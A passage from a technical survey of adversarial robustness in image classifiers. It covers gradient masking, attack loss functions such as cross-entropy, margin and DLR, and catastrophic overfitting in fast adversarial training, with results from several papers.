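| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 120 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0 | 0 |

Taking the sign partly fixes the second row, because $2\times10^{-9}$ still has a sign. It doesn't help the third, because the sign of zero is zero. In a deep network, some pixels may lose their gradient earlier, because backpropagation multiplies these tiny numbers by other small ones. 64-bit arithmetic raises the two thresholds to about 37 and 745, so the problem still occurs, but only at larger values.

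A model can have large gaps without being any more robust. If a developer multiplies all of the model's logits by 60, the logits for the cat photograph become 300, 180 and 0. The order of the logits stays the same for every image, so the model makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples. But the smallest gap for the photograph is now 120, the gradient of cross-entropy is zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

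Scale also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes. In the original photograph, dog has 20 times the weight of frog, and multiplying the logits by 10 raises that ratio to about $10^{13}$. In exact arithmetic, larger logits would therefore make the signed gradient of cross-entropy more like that of the margin loss, which involves only the strongest wrong class. Dividing the logits has the opposite effect. An attacker can divide them to avoid rounding, but too large a divisor makes the weights nearly equal and allows more cancellation.

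### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

The rescaled margin in AutoAttack is a targeted version of the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed. The basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator, with its minus sign, is the margin loss. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies the top and bottom equally, and adding a constant to all of them changes neither. For the cat photograph the loss is $-2/5 = -0.4$, and it stays at −0.4 when the logits are 60 times larger. It lies between −1 and 0 for a correct prediction and is positive for a wrong one.

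The formula uses the third-highest logit, so it needs at least three classes. Substituting the second-highest logit would not make it work for two classes, because the ratio would be −1 for every correct prediction and 1 for every wrong one. This step function has the same useless gradient as the 0-1 loss.

The plain margin loss already solves the problem of scale for PGD, because multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the loss's gradient by the same constant and leaves every sign unchanged. The denominator of DLR varies with the image, so it also changes the direction of the attack, which can make the attack weaker or stronger.

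### Zero gradients in ballot-reading models

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found vanishing gradients in undefended models. Machines that count paper ballots must decide whether a voter has filled in a small oval, or "bubble". The researchers trained six kinds of model to do this from greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. The models ranged from a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters to transformers with about 56 million. One training set had only clearly blank or filled bubbles. The other, the combined set, added about 424,000 artificial images close to the boundary between blank and filled.

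They then ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of about 8/255 on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the gradient was zero at every pixel. For a ResNet-20 trained on the bubbles alone, the first gradient was zero for all 1,000 images. For a network with three convolutional layers, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the blank ones. The average probability of the wrong class on the blank bubbles was about $10^{-21}$, which is still within the range of 32-bit numbers. The linear classifier had no zero gradients.

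To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer of a ResNet-20 by hand for two similar images from the same class. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6 and a gradient of zero. The second had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a wrong-class probability of $1.3\times10^{-16}$ and a usable gradient. They attribute the zero gradient to underflow. However, the first image's logit gap of 97.8 corresponds to a wrong-class probability of about $3\times10^{-43}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can still store as a subnormal number. The zero gradient therefore means that the calculation discarded subnormal numbers, which lowers the logit gap at which underflow occurs from about 103 to 87. Mahmood and colleagues also blame a shortened number format that Nvidia chips use for speed. That format has fewer digits but the same range, so it can make the logits less accurate but would not cause underflow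 by itself.

Because the task has two classes, they dropped the denominator of DLR and were left with the margin loss. They ran Auto-PGD with each loss on 1,000 correctly classified bubbles. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model (training set) | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 (combined) | cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
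| | margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 (bubbles) | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | margin | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Three-layer network (combined) | cross-entropy | 100 | 82.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| | margin | 100 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so any accuracy above zero at that budget means the attack failed. The first row also cannot be a valid measure of robustness, because a larger budget never makes a model harder to fool. Both signs of failure disappear with the margin loss.

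The ResNet-20 trained only on bubbles had zero cross-entropy gradients on every image, so the cross-entropy attack tested almost nothing. Even so, it gave the same result as the better attack, which used the margin loss: the model kept full accuracy at 8/255 under both. For the linear classifier and one of the two transformers, the choice of loss made practically no difference at any budget.

The change takes only a few lines of code. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the security-testing library SecML-Torch, uses a difference of logits as the PGD loss and brings the example model's robust accuracy to zero. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) instead proposes an attack loss that limits the rounding error itself.

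### Three causes in ordinary image classifiers

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reported gradient masking in classifiers without a defence five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to see it. Lee and Chandrakasan trained networks in the ordinary way on three image collections and identified three reasons why attacks on them failed.

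The attacker's gradient can vanish when the loss is close to zero. In a small CIFAR-10 network, many of the images still classified correctly after FGSM had a cross-entropy below $10^{-8}$, which for two classes means a gap between the logits above 18. Large weights inflate the logits, so weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduces the problem. Correcting for the near-zero loss lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.7 percentage points in a network trained without weight decay and by 4.5 points in one trained with it.

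Lee and Chandrakasan preferred to correct this by making the second most likely class $t$ the target and lowering $-\log p_t$ instead of raising $-\log p_y$. This works because the weights in the gradient derived above become the probabilities of all classes other than $t$, so the correct class now has a weight close to 1. Dividing the logits by a constant also helped, but usually less.

The second reason was that common network components have kinks. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, so the gradient contains no information about units currently at zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient similarly omits the other values. An FGSM perturbation of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units on or off and changed which value was largest in 20.6% of the pooling windows, which made the original gradient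 inaccurate. Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for this by using smooth approximations in the gradient, as in the attack on MeanSparse.

The table gives accuracies in percent at a budget of 4/255, before and after both corrections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data set and network | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
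| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalisation | 28.66 | 6.89 | 6.26 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 21.90 | 5.94 | 0.02 | 0 |
| SVHN, wide ResNet | 49.74 | 34.30 | 4.06 | 3.69 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.32 | 7.44 | 7.94 | 4.22 |

PGD has much less to gain because its small steps switch fewer units and it recomputes the gradient after each one. The comparison is also fairer for PGD, since Lee and Chandrakasan gave the uncorrected version enough random starts to match the number of attempts. Plain FGSM has no random start, so some of its larger drop may come from the extra attempts.

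The third reason was that the attack took too few steps. A network trained with excessive weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy against five steps of PGD, compared with 0.12% for one trained without any penalty. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy also fell below 0.1%, so weight decay had only appeared to improve robustness because the five-step attack was too short.

### Probability scattered over several classes

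Cancellation is harder to notice than a vanishing gradient because the loss keeps rising instead of staying where it was. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found that some failed attacks raised the cross-entropy as much as successful ones, or more. In the ten failures with the largest increase, the probability had spread over several wrong classes, none of which had overtaken the correct one. They call this a gradient trap. It is an example, in a trained network, of the range between $\ln 2$ and $\ln K$ described in the previous section.

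They tested five adversarially trained networks with perturbations computed on the network itself and on others, and counted an image as robust only if every attack on it failed. With cross-entropy alone, robust accuracy was between 61.6% and 62.9%. Adding 21 other losses, most of them aimed at a particular class, lowered it by 5.1 to 6.1 points. This drop overstates the weakness of cross-entropy, because the larger set also makes 22 times as many attempts. The strongest single attack with any of the losses lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points more than the strongest with cross-entropy. Most of the drop therefore came from different attacks succeeding on different images.

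### When one term of the margin dominates

The margin loss avoids both faults of cross-entropy, but an attack on it still has only local information. Its gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises the strongest wrong logit, $z_{\max}$, and one that lowers the correct logit, $z_y$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{margin} = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y).$$

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when the two terms conflict and one is much larger. In its illustration, the input is a single number, currently 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct logit steeply, so the attack goes right. But the wrong logit also falls and stays below the correct one, so the prediction is still correct at +2. Moving left would have raised the wrong logit above the correct one. Since there are only two classes here,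 Proposition 1 of Robey and colleagues guarantees that the maximum of the margin is an adversarial example, but the gradient leads away from it.

Ma and colleagues measure this conflict in an image classifier using the pixels where the gradients of $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$ have opposite signs. They sum the magnitude of the margin's gradient over the pixels where the $z_{\max}$ gradient is larger in magnitude ($r_1$) and, separately, over those where the $-z_y$ gradient is larger ($r_2$). The imbalance ratio is $\max(r_1/r_2,\; r_2/r_1)$. It was high for several defended CIFAR-10 networks, and on four of them PGD worked better when it raised $z_{\max}$ alone than when it maximised the whole margin. On a network with standard adversarial training, maximising the whole margin worked better.

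Their margin decomposition attack uses this finding. It runs PGD several times with 100 steps each. For the first 20 steps it alternates between runs, raising only $z_{\max}$ in one and lowering only $z_y$ in the next, and for the remaining 80 it maximises the full margin. The step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to zero in each stage. These are the accuracies left on the four networks and on the one with standard adversarial training, in percent:

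| Training method | PGD | Auto-PGD with DLR | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 51.82 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral | 61.20 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Sensible | 60.61 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 34.19 |
| Standard (PGD) | 45.32 | 51.22 | 44.70 | 44.45 |

The first four methods appear to beat standard adversarial training by 15 to 28 points under PGD, but they are 8 to 10 points worse under AutoAttack. Running PGD with more restarts and steps does not correct the ranking, since the network trained with adversarial interpolation still classified 70.7% of a sample of images correctly after 100 restarts of 400 steps each. The last row also shows that DLR can be much weaker than ordinary PGD.

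Ma and colleagues varied the initial step size and found that larger steps account for part of the new attack's strength. Their experiment with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the loss at random nearby points, tests the effect of the loss more cleanly. With the same number of steps and queries, the two-stage loss raised SPSA's success rate by 11 to 17 points on three of these networks. The obstacle is therefore partly in the shape of the loss, and an attack does not avoid it by estimating the gradient differently.

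Ma and colleagues call a defence susceptible if their attack lowers its accuracy more than 2 points further than the best single untargeted attack does. Six of the 17 defences were susceptible, and the largest difference was 6.4 points. Three of the six train with label smoothing, which replaces the fully certain label with a softer one, and the researchers suspect it is a cause. The imbalance ratio is less useful as a warning, because one network had a higher ratio than the "sensible" one but almost 12 points more accuracy under the same attack. AutoAttack had already uncovered nearly all of the overestimation. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of its attacks with versions of their own, no defence's accuracy fell by more than 0.4 points.

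### Searching for attack losses automatically

People designed all of these losses by hand. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) used genetic programming to search for better ones. This method repeatedly mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the most successful. The formulas combined the logits, the label and the constants 0 and 1 using twelve operations, such as addition, exponentials and softmax. Each formula's score was the number of images, out of 1,000, that PGD-10 could get misclassified with that formula as its loss. One search covered 50 generations of 100 formulas.

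With 100 attack steps, the best formulas lowered accuracy on the ten adversarially trained models used for the search by 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the best hand-made loss did. A single search was not reliable. When the researchers repeated the search 15 times on each of six models, 8 to 12 of the 15 searches per model beat the hand-made losses. The researchers then simplified the results into five short formulas and tried them on seven other CIFAR-10 models with three budgets. The best of the five improved on the hand-made losses by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

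One of the five shows how such a formula can help:

$$L = \sum_j \exp\!\Big(10\,\frac{p_j}{\max_i p_i}\Big).$$

While the prediction is still correct, $\max_i p_i$ is $p_y$, and the ratio for a wrong class is $e^{m_j}$. The gradient is a weighted sum of the same directions $\nabla_x m_j$ as for cross-entropy, but with weights $10\,e^{m_j}\exp(10\,e^{m_j})$. Suppose two wrong classes have 90% and 60% of the correct class's probability. Cross-entropy weights them 3 to 2, while this loss weights them about 30 to 1. The attack therefore concentrates on the more probable wrong class, and the other can cancel little of its gradient. The gradient still saturates when the model is very confident, because these weights also go to zero.

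No hand-designed loss was best in every case. With Auto-PGD and a budget of 8/255, accuracy on each of the other seven models was 0.2 to 1.2 points higher under DLR than under the plain margin loss, so DLR's denominator slightly weakened the attack on those models. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger than the margin loss on two of the seven.

Three of the models in these experiments also appear in Ma and colleagues' tests, with the same accuracy on unaltered images. On these models, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than under the best loss found by search. A good loss can therefore make a single gradient attack nearly as strong as AutoAttack's full set of four attacks, at least on models whose gradients are still informative.

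## How training learns to defeat a one-step attack

The attacks described so far target a fixed model. During adversarial training, the model changes after every attack, and each update lowers the loss at the point the attack just reached. With a one-step attack, an update can do this by making the model more robust or by reshaping the loss surface so that the next step reaches a point where the loss is low.

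FGSM chooses its point with a linear approximation of the loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)\cdot\delta$$

On the right-hand side, each pixel contributes its change multiplied by its gradient entry. The largest value within the budget therefore comes from moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the FGSM perturbation. The predicted worst-case loss is

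$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The approximation is a second surrogate on top of cross-entropy, and it is exact only if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. FGSM training does not minimise this predicted value, which would at least penalise steep gradients. It minimises the actual loss at the point that the approximation picks.

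For example, an input might have a single pixel, a budget of 1 and a loss of $1+\sin(\pi\delta)$. The slope at $\delta=0$ is $\pi$, so the approximation predicts a loss of $1+\pi\approx 4.14$ at $\delta=1$. The actual loss there is 1, the same as without an attack. A step half as long would have reached a loss of 2, the true maximum.

Now let the loss be $1+A\sin(\pi\delta)$, where the model's parameters determine the height $A$ of the bump, between 0 and 1. The worst-case loss is $1+A$, so a robust model needs a small $A$. But the loss at the FGSM point is 1 for every $A$, so its derivative with respect to $A$ is zero and FGSM training does not reduce $A$.

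### Evidence from ImageNet and handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this kind of solution in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with one-step adversarial examples and a perturbation budget of 16/256. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that raises the probability of the model's least likely class. On average, this attack reached 19% of the loss produced by a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network.

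The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient pointed the wrong way but had not vanished, since its average norm was larger in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10).

To get around this, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that first moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then spends the other half on a gradient step. These are the error rates on ImageNet, in percent:

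| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| One step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| One-step examples made on Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 |
| Random move, then one step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

Two gradient steps work better than a random move followed by one gradient step on the ordinary network, but worse on the adversarially trained one. Close to the image, the adversarially trained network's gradient is therefore a worse starting direction than a random one.

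Examples made on the trained network were also weaker against other models. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only become resistant to the usual one-step examples, its gradient should still have produced perturbations that fool an undefended model.

The results on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits were similar. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reached 17% to 49% of the multi-step loss on ordinary networks, but at most 16% after FGSM training. In one network, adding a random move before the step raised the error rate from 4.3% to 40.6%. The same architecture with input dropout, which randomly removes input pixels during training, had an error rate of about 11% under both attacks. Input dropout did not protect the other architectures as well.

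### Ensemble adversarial training

Training can bend the loss surface because the same parameters determine both the prediction and the attack. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, the program randomly picks either the current model or one of several fixed, pretrained networks for each batch, computes one-step examples on it, and replaces half the images with them. Updates to the model cannot weaken the examples that come from a fixed network.

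The one-step attack's share of the multi-step loss rose from 7% to 13% with two pretrained networks and 18% with three. The highest error rate under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to 34.0% with two and 33.4% with three. But an attacker with access to the parameters could still do about as much damage as before with the random-start and multi-step attacks. Ensemble training therefore reduced the masking and protected against transferred examples, but it did not make the networks robust.

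### Label leaking

FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain information about that label. Suppose the perturbation always brightens an unimportant corner of cat images and darkens the same corner of dog images. Training on FGSM examples can then teach the network to classify images by that corner. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The usual symptom is higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on unaltered images.

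Tramèr and colleagues avoided label leaking in their MNIST experiments by computing the perturbation from the class the model predicts instead of the correct label. Gradient masking still occurred in those networks, so avoiding label leaking is not enough to prevent it.

The accuracies that Robey and colleagues measured for an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network show the symptom clearly, in percent:

| Checkpoint | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD-10 | Auto-PGD |
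| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on validation data | 81.96 | 94.26 | 42.64 | 41.56 |
| Last | 75.43 | 94.22 | 1.49 | 0.00 |

At the last checkpoint, the network classifies 94.22% of FGSM examples correctly but only 75.43% of the original images, so the attack raises accuracy instead of lowering it. FGSM accuracy is also higher than clean accuracy at the best checkpoint, where accuracy under PGD-10 is still 42.64%, so this symptom does not indicate whether robustness has collapsed.

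### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. During training on one-step attacks, the model suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, while its accuracy under the training attack stays high or jumps. Robust overfitting is a different, slower decline. According to *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, catastrophic overfitting is more common with one-step attacks but also occurs with others.

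*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one step approximated the inner maximisation well for most of the run before becoming useless. The two accuracies were close before the collapse, unlike at Robey and colleagues' best checkpoint, and it is unclear why the experiments differ.

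The collapse looks instantaneous only because most developers test once per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints throughout the critical period and found that the collapse lasted about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training perturbation and the PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to zero. Its decline began 200 to 300 batches before the collapse and was the only warning Pan found. Images the model had classified with a small margin lost their robustness first.

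After the collapse, the model was still 86% accurate against a PGD attack with three steps of size 2/255. Three such steps cannot use the full perturbation budget of 8/255, so a developer who monitors training with a short attack may see measured robustness rise just as actual robustness disappears.

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in small networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, and found that a single filter can make the loss curved enough for FGSM to fail.

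### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues' remedy is to start FGSM from a random point within the budget, as PGD does, and to clip the result to the budget after a step of size $\alpha$. Their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 were:

| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the original image | 0.00 | 12 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 44.01 | 12 |
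| Random start, step 10/255 | 46.06 | 12 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 0.00 | 12 |
| PGD with seven steps | 50.69 | 69 |

They suspected that random starts help by varying the perturbations, since plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by making PGD-10 perturbations also move every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ during training. The resulting networks kept 50.64% accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so variety was not essential.

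Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For steps up to $2\epsilon$, the mean squared change per pixel is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}.$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, the root-mean-square perturbation per coordinate is 7.1. With a step of 16, it is 8, the same as for plain FGSM, and Wong and colleagues' random start failed at that step size. A shorter perturbation helps because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance.

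If this is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work about as well as the random start. With early stopping, which keeps a checkpoint from before the collapse, it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full-length FGSM. Similarly, in the sine example, a step of 7/8 lands on a loss of $1+0.38A$, so training on that point does lower the bump. But a bump with a slightly shorter period would defeat the shorter step too.

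Random starts raised the largest perturbation budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. Early stopping preserves some robustness at larger budgets, although at 16/255 robust accuracy was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

### Penalties on a curved loss

Shortening the step leaves the cause in place, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned to the curvature itself. They define gradient alignment as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

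$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\big].$$

Alignment is 1 for a linear loss, and FGSM then finds the exact maximum. In the sine example, alignment is 0 because the slope has the same sign as at the centre over half of the interval and the opposite sign over the other half. In the FGSM run, alignment fell sharply at the moment of the collapse.

Their method, GradAlign, computes both gradients for each training image and adds to the FGSM loss a penalty that grows as the cosine between them falls below 1. They reported that it prevented catastrophic overfitting even at larger budgets, where the other fast methods they tested failed, and gave robustness close to that of PGD-10 training. The drawback is extra computation, because updating the parameters now requires differentiating a gradient.

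ELLE, a later method, avoids this by calculating its penalty directly from loss values. It picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value given by a straight line between the losses at the first two. In the sine example, the loss is 1 at both 0 and 1, so a straight line gives 1 at the midpoint. The actual loss there is 2, so the penalty is 1.

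### Stronger noise

Noise can also make the loss more linear without an explicit penalty. N-FGSM draws its random start from a wider range than the perturbation budget and does not clip the resulting perturbation. Its perturbations can therefore be longer than FGSM's, so shorter perturbations cannot fully explain why random starts work.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) arrives at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning logits instead of gradients halved the training time and improved the results. The alignment term then proved unnecessary as long as noise was still added to the image. Further tests indicated that the noise helps by making the loss more nearly linear rather than by making the training images more varied.

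### How the remedies compare

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods using the same networks and settings and a budget of 8/255. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy (%) under AutoAttack over three runs, and the training time for CIFAR-10. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped to develop, removes label information during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Minutes |
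| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 33 |
| Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 | 49 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 32 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 43 |
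| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10 and average the weights over time for every fast method. The table therefore understates how often these methods collapse.

GradAlign and N-FGSM are about equally robust on CIFAR-10, but GradAlign takes almost three times as long. On TinyImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD training, so using a one-step attack saved no time.

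ELLE's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack is consistent with two runs near 47% accuracy and one near 3%. The same reasoning gives about 52% under 50-step PGD for the two good runs and 37% for the bad one. If these estimates are right, the bad run produced a model that looked moderately robust under a fairly long PGD attack but had almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Penalizing curvature at random points evidently does not rule out masking.

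### Recent explanations of the collapse

Work from 2025 and 2026 describes the collapse in several ways but has not settled on one cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss it is supposed to raise. In the sine example, an FGSM step with a budget of 1.5 would lower the loss from 1 to 0. A few such examples appear before the collapse, and the paper proposes penalising them. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a version of this method combined with N-FGSM reached 47.38% on CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65.

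*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training images that a model learns to associate with a particular answer. In this comparison, the FGSM perturbation acts as the pattern, much as in label leaking. LIET's good results fit this explanation, though they could have other causes.

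*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share. The paper compared checkpoints from before and after the collapse, so the disappearance of these features could be a consequence of the collapse.

Pan's explanation concerns the parameters. He took a collapsed network and the running average of its weights, which was still robust, and moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. Training therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back toward the average, just as FGSM training in the sine example does not push $A$ toward any particular value.

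This explains well why networks do not recover, but less convincingly why they collapse. Pan suggests that the weights drift under random noise, but he made these measurements on plain FGSM training, where he reports that the drift has a persistent direction.

His remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best value. He added it to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, about the same as for PGD training with averaged weights. But only one of the four runs triggered a reset, so the other three are not evidence that it works. The method is also sensitive to the threshold, since one run collapsed to 7.94%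 when it was raised from 8 to 10 points. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights.

One of the runs without resets ended with 59.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 but 7.57% test accuracy under AutoAttack. A developer who relied on PGD-10, the usual validation attack, would have thought the model was robust.

### Larger budgets

At 8/255, several one-step methods now come close to PGD training in well under half the time. That budget is an easy test, because random starts alone worked up to 9/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments. In Pan and Yao's table, a method that only delays the collapse to a somewhat larger budget would look the same as one that prevents it.

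Pan also used 8/255 throughout, so neither of these comparisons shows that one-step training is reliable at 16/255. GradAlign's 2020 results are more encouraging, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured them using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. ELLE's result on CIFAR-10 is a reason to repeat the measurement with AutoAttack. Large budgets also cause separate convergence problems, which affect multi-step training too.

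## Training against a margin-based attack

A developer can also strengthen the training attack by giving it a better objective instead of more steps. According to Proposition 1 of Robey and colleagues, the margin loss is the right objective for a fixed model, because maximizing it exactly finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. If this analysis carries over to training, networks trained against the margin loss should be more robust than those trained against cross-entropy.

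Attacking the margin also gives the defender a slightly tighter bound on the worst 0-1 loss. Suppose the attack finds the point that exactly maximises the margin, and training then minimises cross-entropy there. If the image has an adversarial example within the budget, this point is one, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$. The worst 0-1 loss is therefore at most the cross-entropy at this point divided by $\ln 2$. This bound is never looser than the earlier one, which used the maximum cross-entropy over the whole budget. In the three-class example above, the cross-entropy in the bound falls from 0.970 to 0.920.

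Both arguments assume an exact attack, but training can move the parameters towards networks on which a real attack fails.

### Changing the attacker's loss

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied the attacker's loss and the defender's loss separately. They trained a wide ResNet with 36 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The training attack always took ten PGD steps of size 2/255, but it maximised cross-entropy, KL divergence or the usual margin loss, measured against the strongest wrong class.

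The defender's loss was either cross-entropy on the perturbed image, as in standard adversarial training, or the TRADES loss, which is cross-entropy on the clean image plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Gowal and colleagues trained all six combinations with and without 500,000 extra images that another classifier had labelled.

They tested each network with two attacks of different strength. The weaker one was 40-step PGD on the margin loss. The stronger one combined Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss and the multi-targeted attack from 2019. This combination leaves out two of AutoAttack's four attacks, FAB and Square Attack, but on two published models it came within 0.06 points of the full set. The accuracies, in percent, were:

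| Defender's loss | Attacker's loss | Weaker test | Stronger test | Weaker test, extra images | Stronger test, extra images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | cross-entropy | 53.87 | 50.80 | 61.46 | 58.41 |
| Standard | KL | 50.67 | 48.53 | 59.49 | 56.89 |
| Standard | margin | 54.72 | 48.79 | 61.53 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 54.19 | 52.76 | 61.25 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 53.85 | 51.91 | 61.11 | 59.45 |
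| TRADES | margin | 54.47 | 51.28 | 61.37 | 57.82 |

With the standard loss, the networks trained against the margin scored 5.9 and 6.4 points lower on the stronger test than on PGD-40, about twice the drop for those trained against cross-entropy. They ranked first of six on PGD-40 both with and without extra images, but on the stronger test they ranked fifth in one case and last in the other.

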